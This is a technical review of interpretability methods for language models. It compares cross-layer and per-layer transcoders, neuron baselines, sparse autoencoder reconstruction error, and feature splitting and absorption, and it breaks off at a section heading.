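Path length is the number of edges from a token to the output, weighted by influence. Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders are almost equal in completeness, so errors supply about a fifth of the input at a typical step in both. Their replacement scores differ greatly, and path length can account for most of the difference. If each step retains 80%, the cross-layer paths retain $0.8^{2.3} = 0.60$ and the per-layer paths retain $0.8^{3.7} = 0.44$. Using the per-layer transcoders' own figure of 0.78 per step lowers their result to 0.40. The cross-layer transcoders' advantage on this score therefore seems to come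 mainly from shorter paths rather than from features that capture more at each step.

This arithmetic is only rough, because the numbers appear to describe single prompts. The path lengths accompany graphs for an analogy about capital cities, and the scores accompany graphs for a sentence from patent text that ends in "telephone". Ameisen and colleagues also averaged both measures over a larger set of prompts (260 for graph evaluation) and plotted the results. The averages also show that switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the scores most, while adding features gave diminishing improvements.

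### What makes the paths shorter

Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the 18-layer model should answer "Denmark". In the graph from per-layer transcoders, one path has seven steps that all involve Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder represents the same content with features in layer 1 that write to all the later layers.

This repetition preserves information from early layers. In many models, the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer, and each layer's normalization divides by that norm, so information from an early layer fades unless later layers amplify it. Per-layer transcoders need a new feature for each round of amplification, and the trace ends wherever one is missing. A cross-layer transcoder avoids these gaps because a single feature can write to all the later layers.

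The shorter graph may also leave out steps that the original model takes. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two groups then strengthen each other over several layers, but the cross-layer graph doesn't show this. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model works this way, the cross-layer transcoder gets the right output by a different route. The replacement score can't detect this, because it measures how much influence comes from errors, not whether the remaining steps match the model's.

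The use of absolute values is another limitation. When large contributions cancel, a graph can have high scores even though errors determine the outcome. Suppose a feature has incoming edges of 5 and $-4$ from other features and 1 from an error. Its preactivation is 2, but would be 1 without the error. The error accounts for half of the preactivation but only a tenth of the absolute total. Both scores also take the frozen attention patterns as given, so even a score of 1 would leave those patterns unexplained.

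The scores also vary from prompt to prompt, and an average can hide complete failures, such as the malware request with scrambled spelling, where errors obscured the source of the refusal. Ameisen and colleagues say their graph measures are useful for flagging such prompts. This matters especially for safety work, since people who try to get around a model's refusals often write in ways that are rare in training data.

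### The cost of a readable graph

Both scores above are for complete graphs, which are too large to read. When Ameisen and colleagues prune a graph, they count the removed nodes as errors, so the scores fall. Their example is an acronym prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG":

| Share of influence kept when choosing nodes | Nodes left | Graph completeness |
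|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 137 loses little, but cutting it further to 55 loses 13 points. The loss also compounds over steps. If each step keeps 70% of the influence, a path of 2.3 edges would keep about 44%. So a graph small enough to study node by node leaves much of the behaviour unexplained, even on a prompt that suits the method.

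The diagrams that readers usually see are smaller still. Ameisen and colleagues group related features by hand and show only the groups they consider most interesting. They deliberately don't score these diagrams, because the diagrams omit dull but necessary parts, such as features that recognize a prompt as a math problem. No score measures the imprecision of their feature labels either, which they consider much too coarse to account for exactly when a feature is active.

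### Neurons as a replacement model

Neurons came last in all of these comparisons, but Ameisen and colleagues tested a weak version of neurons. They applied the same activation threshold to every layer and, as Arora and colleagues object, never ran their tracing method on the full set of neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, published in October 2026, tests neurons more fairly on open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families.

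The researchers kept a fixed number of neurons in each layer, usually the 32, 64 or 128 with the largest absolute activations, and set the rest to zero. In the Qwen 3 models, the activation a neuron needs to be selected grows about tenfold from early to late layers, so a single threshold for the whole model would remove far too many neurons in early layers or far too few in late ones. They also treated each neuron as two units, one for positive and one for negative activations.

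They judged each replacement by its FVU and by its KL divergence, which measures how far the next-token probabilities are from the original model's and is 0 if they are identical. Pruning alone worked badly, as in the earlier tests. On Gemma 3 4B, the FVU was above 1, which is worse than always predicting the average MLP output. They then trained a correction for each layer,

$$\hat{y} = W y + b,$$

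where $y$ is the output of the pruned MLP. With this correction, the KL divergence fell below that of the transcoders, although the transcoders still had a much lower FVU. The pattern was similar on the other models. Adding more trained terms to the correction lowered the FVU further but not the KL divergence.

A replacement can have a high FVU but a low KL divergence if its errors lie in directions that later layers hardly use. The researchers conclude that part of what transcoders learn improves the reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour.

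The comparison is uneven, though, because the researchers trained the correction to lower the KL divergence directly and describe no such training for the transcoders. A fair test would give both the same correction. Multiplying the MLP output by $W$ also gives each neuron a new output direction while leaving its activation unchanged, so the corrected neurons are no longer quite the model's own. Together they are something like a narrow transcoder whose encoder comes from the original model. The experiment does show that a few dozen neuron activations per layer hold enough information to approximate the model's predictions well.

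The researchers also built attribution graphs from neurons, using RelP to handle the nonlinear steps, and compared their replacement scores with those of transcoder graphs on 30 prompts, keeping the number of active units equal. With 10 to 100 units active per token, the transcoders from Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind's newer collection, scored higher than neurons, but transcoders with the TopK rule did not. This is close to the comparison that Arora and colleagues asked for. It shows that tracing through neurons works, but that in graphs of a practical size, good transcoders leave less of the influence to errors.

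The two kinds of unit also differ in the concepts they represent. On 113 text classification tasks, the best single neuron matched or beat the best single transcoder feature in all eight models tested. But transcoder features were much better at detecting specific two-word phrases such as "social security". The researchers selected the best unit for each of 1,500 phrases and checked the text that activated it most. In Gemma 3 4B, that text contained the phrase for 75.6% of the transcoder features and essentially none of the neurons.

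In a sorting task used to compare the readability of neurons and features, Claude Haiku 4.5 saw ten passages for each of two units and had to say which unit a further passage belonged to. It was about as accurate for neurons as for features when all the passages came from the units' strongest activations, but clearly less accurate for neurons when the passages covered the whole range of activations. Pruning keeps mostly strong activations, so the neurons in a pruned graph are easier to read than neurons in general.

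### Transcoder features that copy neurons

When the researchers compared graphs from neurons and from transcoders, they noticed that many nodes were nearly the same in both. To count these cases, they needed an input direction for each neuron. In the gated MLPs of these models, a neuron's activation is $a = \sigma(g)\,u$, where $g = w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x$, $u = w_{\text{up}} \cdot x$ and $\sigma$ is a function such as SiLU. For large positive $g$, $\sigma(g) \approx g$, so $a \approx gu$ and

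$$\nabla_x a \approx u\, w_{\text{gate}} + g\, w_{\text{up}}.$$

If $g$ and $u$ are about equally large, this points along $w_{\text{up}} + w_{\text{gate}}$ when $u$ is positive and along $w_{\text{up}} - w_{\text{gate}}$ when $u$ is negative. The researchers call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder is close to one of these directions and its decoder is close to the same neuron's output direction, usually with both cosine similarities above 0.7.

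That test is strict because a random direction in the residual stream of Gemma 3 4B would typically have a cosine below 0.1 with even the closest of the 20,480 neuron directions. The model has 10,240 neurons per layer, and its residual stream has 2,560 dimensions.

Neuron features are rare in most dictionaries but are often active. In the smaller of two Gemma Scope 2 settings for Gemma 3 4B, they made up 7% of the features in the second half of the layers and 53% of the active ones. Across 13 public transcoders, their share of active features in later layers ranged from 14% to 59%, with a median of 51%. In attribution graphs, they made up about 40% or more of the feature nodes in the last third of the layers and at most 33% in the first third.

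A neuron feature copies its neuron only approximately. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, neuron features were active in a subset of the contexts where their matching neurons were among the top 32, and about a third as often. A transcoder may therefore still make a neuron easier to interpret by dropping some of its weaker or unrelated uses. But if a graph consists mostly of neuron features, a researcher could have found much the same nodes without training a transcoder.

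### What a second training run finds again

If a feature reflects something in the model, a second transcoder trained on the same data should find it too. The researchers trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting point. They counted a feature as stable if the other transcoder had a feature whose encoder and decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with its own.

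| Features in the dictionary | Stable | Neuron features | Both | Share of stable features that are neuron features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 | 78% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 10,200 | 9,600 | 74% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 | 67% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 | 48% |

As the paper claims, most stable features are neuron features at every width except the largest, where the share is just under half. Widening the dictionary from 256,000 to 1 million features added only about 1,600 stable ones. The 22,000 stable features make up roughly 2% of the largest dictionary and 14% of its activations. By comparison, the layer has 20,480 neurons if each sign counts separately.

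These results don't extend to all transcoders. A dictionary of 262,000 features that used JumpReLU instead of TopK had 67,000 stable features, of which at most 13,000, under a fifth, could be neuron features. The researchers report this in an appendix and don't explain the other stable features. This exception matters because Gemma Scope 2 and the dictionaries of Ameisen and colleagues both use JumpReLU. The result suggests that a well-trained transcoder can find a good deal of repeatable structure that no single neuron represents.

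Some of the instability in the TopK dictionaries may come from training. Features that matched a neuron ended up almost perpendicular to their random starting directions, but the other features had a median cosine of 0.48 with theirs, so many had kept part of a random direction. In the JumpReLU dictionary tested, most features in use had moved well away from their starting directions, whether or not they matched a neuron. Korznikov and colleagues had already shown that SAEs with largely random directions can score well on common benchmarks, so good scores would not rule out this problem.

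The researchers then initialized the encoder with neuron directions instead of random ones. The transcoder reached the same loss sooner, and the share of features whose encoder had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with some neuron rose from 11% to 92%. Two dictionaries with very different encoders can therefore predict an MLP's output equally well, so researchers can't use prediction quality to choose between the two sets of nodes.

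### Whether the other features matter

The paper's evidence that neuron features matter most comes from the Jacobian, a matrix of how much each coordinate of a layer's output changes in response to a small change in each coordinate of its input. If a transcoder computes its outputs the same way the MLP does, the two Jacobians should be similar. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, their cosine similarity was about 0.3. Neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, while the other features together reached about 0.05. In the later layers, pruned neurons matched or exceeded the full transcoder.

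A feature with a low score here can still be useful. The Jacobian covers small changes in every direction, including many that never occur on real text, and a transcoder isn't trained to reproduce the MLP's response to those. But the low scores do mean that a researcher can't assume the features that aren't neuron copies describe how the MLP computes its output.

The paper reports two cases with different results. In one, the transcoders mostly reproduced neurons that had already been identified. Feucht and colleagues had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. In transcoders for that layer, only the features that copied these neurons had a strong effect on addition, and ablating their contributions lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

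The other case is a prompt that asks for the translation of the Russian word for "red". Gemma 3 4B has no neuron for "red" in layer 22 and instead activates three polysemantic ones. The transcoder has features specific to "red", each combining two to four neurons. On text where such a feature is active, the activations of its neurons form a cluster separate from their unrelated uses. The researchers take this as preliminary evidence that transcoders can separate meanings that neurons mix.

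Almost all of these results concern per-layer transcoders. The researchers also looked briefly at two small cross-layer transcoders and found that the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron (correlations from $-0.59$ to $-0.93$, depending on the model and layer). Some of this correlation follows from the design, since a feature that writes to ten layers can hardly match a neuron that writes to one. But it still means that the features that shorten the paths in a cross-layer graph have the least direct counterparts in the original model.

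## What the reconstruction error contains

The reconstruction error shrinks as a dictionary gets wider, but how far it can shrink depends on what it contains. If it consists of features that the dictionary hasn't learned yet, adding more features will remove it. If the model also represents information in ways that a few active directions can't capture, some error will remain at any practical width, and feature graphs will still contain nodes that nobody can label. Researchers call the unexplained part dark matter and have studied it mostly with SAEs on the residual stream, so their results may not carry over exactly to transcoder errors.

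### A floor under the error

For *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, OpenAI researchers trained TopK SAEs of many widths on GPT-4's residual stream and fitted a formula to the error that remained:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of features in the dictionary, $k$ is the number active per token, and $L$ is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the squared error divided by the error of always predicting the average activation. The first term falls as $n$ grows. The second doesn't contain $n$, so adding features can't bring $L$ below it.

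With 128 active features, the first term is about 0.16 for a dictionary of 131,000 features and 0.05 for one of 16.8 million, while the floor is 0.18. Making the dictionary 128 times as wide therefore lowers the total only from 0.34 to 0.23. Raising the number of active features, $k$, from 32 to 128 reduces the floor slightly, from 0.20 to 0.18.

The researchers hadn't expected the reconstruction error to have a floor, but including one made the formula fit much better. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or even plain noise, which a sparse dictionary learns extremely slowly.

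The floor is an extrapolation from the trained SAE widths, and it can't be a strict mathematical limit. As the paper points out, an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a separate feature for every possible activation, though that dictionary would explain nothing.

Substituting the reconstruction from the researchers' largest SAE, which had 16 million features, into GPT-4 raised the next-token loss to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. A more common measure compares the rise in loss with the rise from setting the residual stream to zero, and by that measure the same SAE recovers 98.2% of the performance. This measure makes even a poor reconstruction look good because zeroing the residual stream is so destructive.

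### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error vectors. They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens. They skipped the first 200 tokens of each passage, which SAEs reconstruct more easily. This left about 247,000 activations. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest.

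One regression predicted the squared length of the error from the activation. It explained between 70 and 95% of the variance in most layers, and less in the first and last few. Another predicted the whole error vector by multiplying the activation by a matrix $b^*$, chosen to minimise

$$\big\|\,b\,x - (x - \hat{x})\,\big\|.$$

One of the two regressions explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. If the errors had been noise unrelated to the activation, neither regression would have explained any variance.

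The SAE's reconstructions are too short, but this does not fully explain why a linear map can predict their error from the activations. The Gemma reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations. If every reconstruction equalled $0.9x$, the error would be $0.1x$, and a linear map could predict it perfectly. The predicted errors would then point in the same direction as the activations, but the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.5.

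Engels and colleagues also compared the errors of narrow and wide SAEs on the same tokens, in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They could predict a wide SAE's squared error well by multiplying a narrow SAE's squared error by a single constant. Wider dictionaries therefore mostly have their largest errors on the same tokens as narrower ones, so a larger dictionary is unlikely to fix a prompt on which error nodes dominate the graph.

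### Absent features, linear error and nonlinear error

Adding the linear prediction of the error to the SAE's reconstruction gives a better approximation of the activation. Engels and colleagues call the variance that is still missing the nonlinear FVU:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = 1 - R^2\big(x,\; \hat{x} + b^*x\big),$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the activation's variance that the sum explains.

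In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the middle layers studied most closely, the nonlinear FVU stayed almost constant as the dictionary got wider at a fixed L0. For example, a narrow SAE might have an FVU of 0.30, half of it linearly predictable, and a wide one an FVU of 0.20, a quarter of it linearly predictable. The nonlinear FVU would be 0.15 for both, so all the improvement would have come from the linearly predictable part.

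In four other layers, however, the nonlinear FVU fell somewhat as SAE width increased, although few SAEs were available there. It also fell when more features were active per token.

Engels and colleagues then extrapolated both trends to wider dictionaries. The total error levelled off above the nonlinear FVU, so they divided it into three parts:

- **Absent features** are the part that disappears as the dictionary gets wider.
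- **Linear error** is the part that stays at any width but that a linear map can predict from the activation.
- **Nonlinear error** is everything the linear map can't predict.

To explain the split, Engels and colleagues assume that an activation is a sparse sum of features plus a dense remainder, which might be noise or something else that a few directions can't represent. The SAE then makes three kinds of error. It leaves out features it hasn't learned, it misses the dense remainder, and it gets the strength or direction of its own features slightly wrong. The earlier toy SAE made the third kind of error when it gave concept B a coefficient of 0.5 instead of 0.9, even though its dictionary contained B's exact direction. Engels and colleagues suspect that this third kind makes up most of the nonlinear error, and that the linearly predictable part consists of the missing features and the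 dense remainder.

They tested this on artificial data where they knew the answer. They treated an SAE's reconstructions as if they were activations and removed some features from the dictionary. They added noise to either the artificial activations, to imitate a dense remainder, or the reconstructions, to imitate the SAE's own mistakes. Their estimate of the dense remainder had a correlation of 0.98 with the noise added to the activations, and their estimate of the SAE's mistakes had a correlation of 0.90 with the noise added to the reconstructions.

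The method failed on other artificial data, built from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions. Without noise, missing features were the only source of error, so the reconstruction and the linear prediction together should have explained the same amount of variance no matter how many features were removed. Instead, the amount changed with the number removed. Engels and colleagues think random directions imitate a language model's features poorly, but the failure shows that the split depends on how the features are arranged.

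### What linear predictability doesn't prove

The error from an ordinary missing feature can look nonlinear. In the earlier example of two rare on-off features that share one number, $x = f_1 - f_2$, suppose the SAE has learned only $f_2$. Its error is then $\text{ReLU}(x)$, and a linear map of $x$ can explain only about half of the error's variance. The other half would count as nonlinear error, although adding $f_1$ to the dictionary would remove it.

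A high score in the linear regression shows that the SAE's error is systematic, but not that it consists of interpretable features. For example, if an SAE's reconstructions are the original activations scaled down by a constant factor, the error is a perfectly linear function of the activations even though no feature is missing.

The linear map does not help with labelling either. For Gemma 2 9B, $b^*$ is a matrix of about 13 million numbers with no sparsity, so it splits one unlabelled error vector into two unlabelled vectors. Engels and colleagues suggest building a small dense component into future SAEs for this part of the error. That would lower the FVU, much as a skip transcoder's linear term does, but the dense component would also have no labelled features.

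### Tests of the split

If the two parts of the error really differ in kind, they should behave differently in other tests. Engels and colleagues ran three.

They first used a linear function of the activation to predict the squared length of the activation itself and of each part of the error. If a vector is a sum of perpendicular unit directions $y_i$, each absent or present at a fixed strength $s_i$, its squared length is the sum of $s_i^2$ over the features present. The dot product of the vector with $a = \sum_i s_i y_i$ equals this sum, so a linear prediction can be exact. Across 329 SAEs, the prediction was almost perfect for the activations and noticeably worse for the nonlinear error than for the linear error. This suggests that the nonlinear error is less like a sum of features than the linear error is.

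They then trained a new SAE on each part of the error from a 16,000-feature SAE, for which the two parts were about equal in size. The new SAEs left an FVU of 0.59 on the nonlinear error and 0.54 on the linear error. Automated interpretability scores were also about five points lower for the features learned from the nonlinear error. Both results point in the direction the hypothesis predicts, but the differences are small. Neither part was easy to reconstruct, and the nonlinear error clearly has some structure, since the SAE trained on it explained 41% of its variance.

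The last test added one part of the error at a time back to the reconstruction and measured how much of the lost next-token performance returned. Each part restored roughly as much as expected from its size, though the linear error may have restored slightly more. The model's predictions therefore depend on the nonlinear error, whatever it contains.

They also tried to reduce the nonlinear error, first by replacing the encoder with gradient pursuit, an iterative search that chooses the features and coefficients for each activation. They kept the dictionary's directions and the number of active features the same. Gradient pursuit takes more computation per token. It lowered the total FVU by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear FVU almost unchanged. This weakens the case that the nonlinear error comes mainly from the SAE's own mistakes, unless most of those mistakes are in the learned directions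 rather than the coefficients.

The other attempt used the SAEs for the parts that add up to the layer's residual stream: the previous residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output. Reconstructions from these SAEs predicted 4 to 14% of the nonlinear error in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and 6 to 10% of the total error. In a circuit, this could connect a small part of an error node to labelled features upstream, but it would leave about nine tenths of the error unexplained.

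### Larger dictionaries and curved activations

Wider dictionaries leave out fewer features, but recent work gives two reasons why progress may be slow. First, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues argue in *The Geometric Wall* (2026) that a layer's activations lie close to a curved surface, which a sparse dictionary has to approximate with flat pieces.

A straight line tangent to a curve with curvature $\kappa$ is about $\kappa s^2/2$ away from the curve at distance $s$ from the point where they touch. For $\kappa = 1$ and $s = 0.2$, the gap is 0.02. Halving $s$ reduces the gap to 0.005 but takes twice as many straight pieces to cover the curve. On a ten-dimensional surface, halving the distance in every direction takes $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times as many pieces. The error for a given dictionary therefore increases with curvature, and it falls more slowly as the dictionary grows if the surface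 has more dimensions.

Zaher and colleagues measured both properties for all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and compared them with the reconstruction errors of 844 public SAEs. In the 9B model, curvature alone accounted for 93% of the variation between layers in how fast the error fell as SAEs got wider. Geometry also predicted this rate in blocks of layers left out of the fit, and did so better than models that used only a layer's depth.

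Curvature and dimension rise and fall together in real layers, so the researchers also trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces where they could vary each separately. Among the surfaces with at least seven dimensions, dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in the rate of improvement and curvature 9%. For the error at the largest width, curvature explained 51% and dimension 23%. The SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly.

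There is less evidence for a lasting floor in real models. Most layers had SAEs of only two widths, too few to tell whether the error was still falling slowly or had nearly stopped, so the researchers could estimate a floor at only six layers, three per model. In each model, the floor was higher in layers with more curvature and more dimensions. The researchers leave open whether the floor would remain with an infinitely wide dictionary.

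The other reason for slow progress is that new features may not go to new concepts. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, consider concepts that vary continuously, so that an SAE can keep lowering its error by covering one concept with more and more features. They suppose that the $i$-th most common concept has frequency $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that giving it $n_i$ features leaves an error of $n_i^{-\beta}$. The SAE then divides its $N$ features to minimise

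$$\sum_i p_i\, n_i^{-\beta}.$$

If $\alpha < \beta$, the number of concepts covered grows in proportion to $N$. If $\alpha > \beta$, so many of the extra features go to common concepts that the number grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, a dictionary 16 times as wide covers only 8 times as many concepts. The error keeps falling, so the FVU can improve while rare concepts are still missing. Nobody knows $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for a real model, so we can't yet say whether real dictionaries are limited in this way.

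### Training on one domain

An SAE can learn rare features with less compute if it is trained on text where they are common. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) cite an example from Templeton and colleagues of features that an SAE failed to learn. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but an SAE with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them. General text mentions most boroughs so rarely that the SAE gains little by learning features for them.

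O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B on about 50 million tokens of medical text, mostly exam questions with answers. These SAEs explained about 15 to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope's general-text SAEs at the same L0, and the model predicted the next token better when it ran on the medical SAEs' reconstructions. The medical SAEs had features for infectious mononucleosis and for the catalase test that distinguishes bacteria, whereas the examples given for one Gemma Scope SAE include features for "often" and for the articles "a" and "an".

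The gain came from the linearly predictable part of the error. A linear map could predict less of the medical SAEs' errors, as expected if they had learned features that the general SAEs lacked. The paper also describes the remaining nonlinear error as smaller, but it reports a higher nonlinear FVU for the medical SAEs, which by the formula means more nonlinear error relative to the activation's variance. Domain training therefore seems to have helped with missing features but not with the nonlinear error, which it may have made slightly worse.

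SAEs trained on a single domain cover a narrower range of text. The main comparison uses medical text, which favours SAEs trained on it, and all the examples have a similar format, so part of the improvement may come from the uniformity of the text rather than its medical content. Researchers also have to know the domain before they train, which suits a study of how a model answers clinical questions but suits safety work less well if the prompts of interest are unusual and unanticipated.

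### Whether the errors are worse than noise

The FVU weights errors in every direction equally, but later layers respond much more strongly to some directions than to others. A 2024 experiment by Gurnee, which Engels and colleagues discuss, seemed to show that SAE errors fall in especially harmful directions, and Gurnee called them pathological. Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with SAE reconstructions, then compared the effect with moving each activation the same distance in a random direction. For the residual stream, the SAE reconstructions changed the next-token predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random moves did, depending on the layer. The gap remained when Gurnee changed only one token, so errors that reinforce one another across tokens can't be the whole explanation.

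Two follow-up studies (Heimersheim and Mendel; Lee and Heimersheim) used a different baseline. They moved the original activation in the direction of the difference between two randomly chosen activations. The effect disappeared against this baseline.

The choice of baseline matters so much because activations vary more in some directions than in others. Suppose the residual stream has 1,000 dimensions and later layers respond to only 50 of them. A random vector has on average 5% of its squared length in those 50. If the SAE error has 15% there, and the change in predictions is proportional to this share, the error has three times the effect of a random vector of the same length. But the model uses those 50 dimensions to distinguish inputs, so the difference between two real activations might also have 15% of its squared length there. In that case, the SAE error has the same effect as a difference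 of the same length between real activations.

The follow-up studies therefore remove the reason to call the errors pathological, since an SAE error does about as much damage as another realistic change of the same size. But SAE errors still do more damage than random vectors of the same size, which mostly change things the model doesn't use, so the error nodes in a graph can't be treated as background noise.

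### What errors contribute to subject-verb agreement

Errors could matter to a circuit because they contain information that the features lack, or because later layers work badly on unusual activations. In 2025, researchers tried to distinguish these explanations by studying subject-verb agreement in Gemma 2 2B. They applied Marks and colleagues' circuit method to prompts like "The girls that the assistants hate". They kept only prompts on which the model strongly preferred the correct verb, because faithfulness scores become erratic when the intact and ablated models differ little.

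They mean-ablated the residual-stream errors at the last token in the first 24 of the 26 layers, and faithfulness fell to 0.13. With the errors still ablated, they restored about 25 influential features in layers 18 and 19 to their original values, and faithfulness rose to between 0.75 and 0.85. Restoring features in layers 16 and 17 alone had little effect.

The experiment shows that much of the damage passes through the restored features, but not what the errors contribute to computing those features. Errors in earlier layers may hold intermediate steps in that computation, but the experiment doesn't establish this. Some of the restored features represent a plural subject, so restoring them gives the model much of the answer directly, and faithfulness would probably have risen whatever the errors contained.

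Patching gives better evidence that the errors hold information. When the researchers replaced the error from a sentence with a singular subject with the error from the matching plural sentence, or the reverse, the model shifted towards the other verb. An error that only kept the activation in its normal range should not have favoured a particular verb.

The group prefers the explanation that the model builds some features gradually over several layers, and that an SAE for a single layer detects only the finished feature. Ordinary features that the SAEs failed to learn, or redundant copies of features they did learn, would explain the results just as well. Splitting the errors into linear and nonlinear parts before ablating them would help to distinguish between these explanations.

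### Training on the model's output

Squared error may be a poor guide to what matters. Braun and colleagues proposed in 2024 to train SAEs on their effect on the model's output instead, an approach that *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* mentions but doesn't adopt. In this end-to-end training, the rest of the model runs on the SAE's reconstruction, and the SAE learns to minimise the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the model's original ones.

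Of the two toy errors discussed earlier, $(0.2, -0.1)$ and $(0.2, 0.2)$, only the second changes the metric $x_1 + 2x_2$. Training on squared error penalises both by similar amounts, whereas training on the output penalises only the second.

Training on KL divergence targets the part of the error that affects predictions, whether it comes from absent features, a dense remainder or the SAE's own mistakes. The rest of the error can stay the same or even grow. In "Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders", for example, neuron replacements with a correction trained on KL divergence gave better predictions than transcoders despite a much higher fraction of variance unexplained (FVU).

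Within one family of SAEs, the two goals conflict less. The OpenAI researchers found that squared error and KL divergence fell together along a smooth curve as they widened dictionaries at a fixed L0, but this relationship broke down when they changed the number of active features after training. Squared error is therefore reasonable for choosing between SAEs that differ only in width, but risky for comparing different methods.

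Training on the output also takes more computation, because every step has to run forward and backward through the later layers. A more serious problem for circuits is that the objective rewards only correct final predictions, so a reconstruction could produce the right token by activating different intermediate features than the original activation does. The SAE would then have a low loss, but the graph built from it would show a computation that the model doesn't perform. Adding a penalty for errors in the later layers' activations would discourage this, but it would also bring back some of the pressure to reconstruct details that don't affect the output.

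## How the node set changes with the dictionary

Retraining a dictionary changes its features as well as its error, so it changes which nodes a circuit can contain. Researchers have tested this by training dictionaries of different widths on the same activations, and by retraining the same dictionary from a different random seed (the number that determines its starting weights). A different width might reasonably give coarser or finer nodes, but differences between seeds are harder to justify because the seed has nothing to do with the model being studied.

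### Feature splitting

In a wider dictionary, several narrow features often cover what one feature covers in a smaller dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) repeats an example from Bricken and colleagues about base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. A small dictionary had a single feature for base64 text, while a larger one had three separate features for letters in base64, digits in base64, and base64 that encodes ASCII text.

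Splitting can also happen within a single dictionary. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for features that detect a word's first letter in Gemma 2 2B. One SAE with about 16,000 features had two for the letter L, one active on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and the other on those that start with a capital "L". They detect such splits by training a classifier on the best feature, then on the best two, and so on. If the second feature greatly improves the classifier, the two features probably share one concept.

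This kind of splitting does little harm to labels, because both L features are easy to recognise and anyone who wants a single "starts with L" feature can combine them.

### Absorption

Absorption is worse for labels because it leaves a general feature with exceptions that nobody would guess from its description. Chanin and colleagues prompted the model for the first letter of a word, trained a linear probe (a simple classifier on the model's activations) for each letter, and compared the probes with features from Gemma Scope SAEs.

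One feature in layer 3 looked like a detector for "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.81 out of 1. But it was inactive on the word "short", even though the probe classified the word correctly and the model could spell it. A different feature, for "short" and variants such as "SHORT", was active instead.

The "short" feature carried the missing information. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the main feature's. But its activation on "short" was about five times as large, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream. Ablating it affected the model's choice of letter far more than ablating any other feature. When the researchers removed the probe's direction from the feature before ablating it, the ablation no longer had a significant effect.

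The sparsity penalty favors this arrangement. Let $u$ and $v$ be orthogonal unit vectors, where $u$ is the direction for "starts with S" and $v$ is the direction for everything else about "short". The activation on "short" is $u + v$. A dictionary with the features $u$ and $v$ uses both, each at strength 1, for a total of 2. A dictionary with the features $u$ and $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ uses only the second, at strength $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the second dictionary has a lower L1 penalty and fewer active features. It doesn't need a separate feature for $v$, because "short" always starts with S.

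Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by training a small SAE on four artificial concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When a specific concept occurred only together with a more general one, the general concept's feature did not activate whenever the specific concept was present, and the specific feature's direction became a mixture of the two.

Absorption appeared in every language-model SAE the study tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the width or sparsity didn't eliminate it. In SAEs with few active features per token, first-letter features tended to miss many words but were usually right when they fired. With more active features per token, the first-letter features caught more words but also fired more often on words that start with other letters.

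The sparsity argument explains why absorption can lower the training loss, but training doesn't always reach the arrangement with the lowest loss. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on artificial data with nested concepts. None recovered the full set of concepts or merged them as the theory predicts for the best solution. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the features typically had a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7 with the closest true concept, and about ten times too many features were active.

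In a circuit, absorption can make one mechanism look like two. A graph for the first letter of "snake" might run from a "starts with S" feature to the answer, while the graph for "short" runs from a "short" feature to the answer. A reader could conclude that the model looks up the spelling of "short" as a special case, when the difference may come entirely from the dictionary.

### Small dictionaries are incomplete

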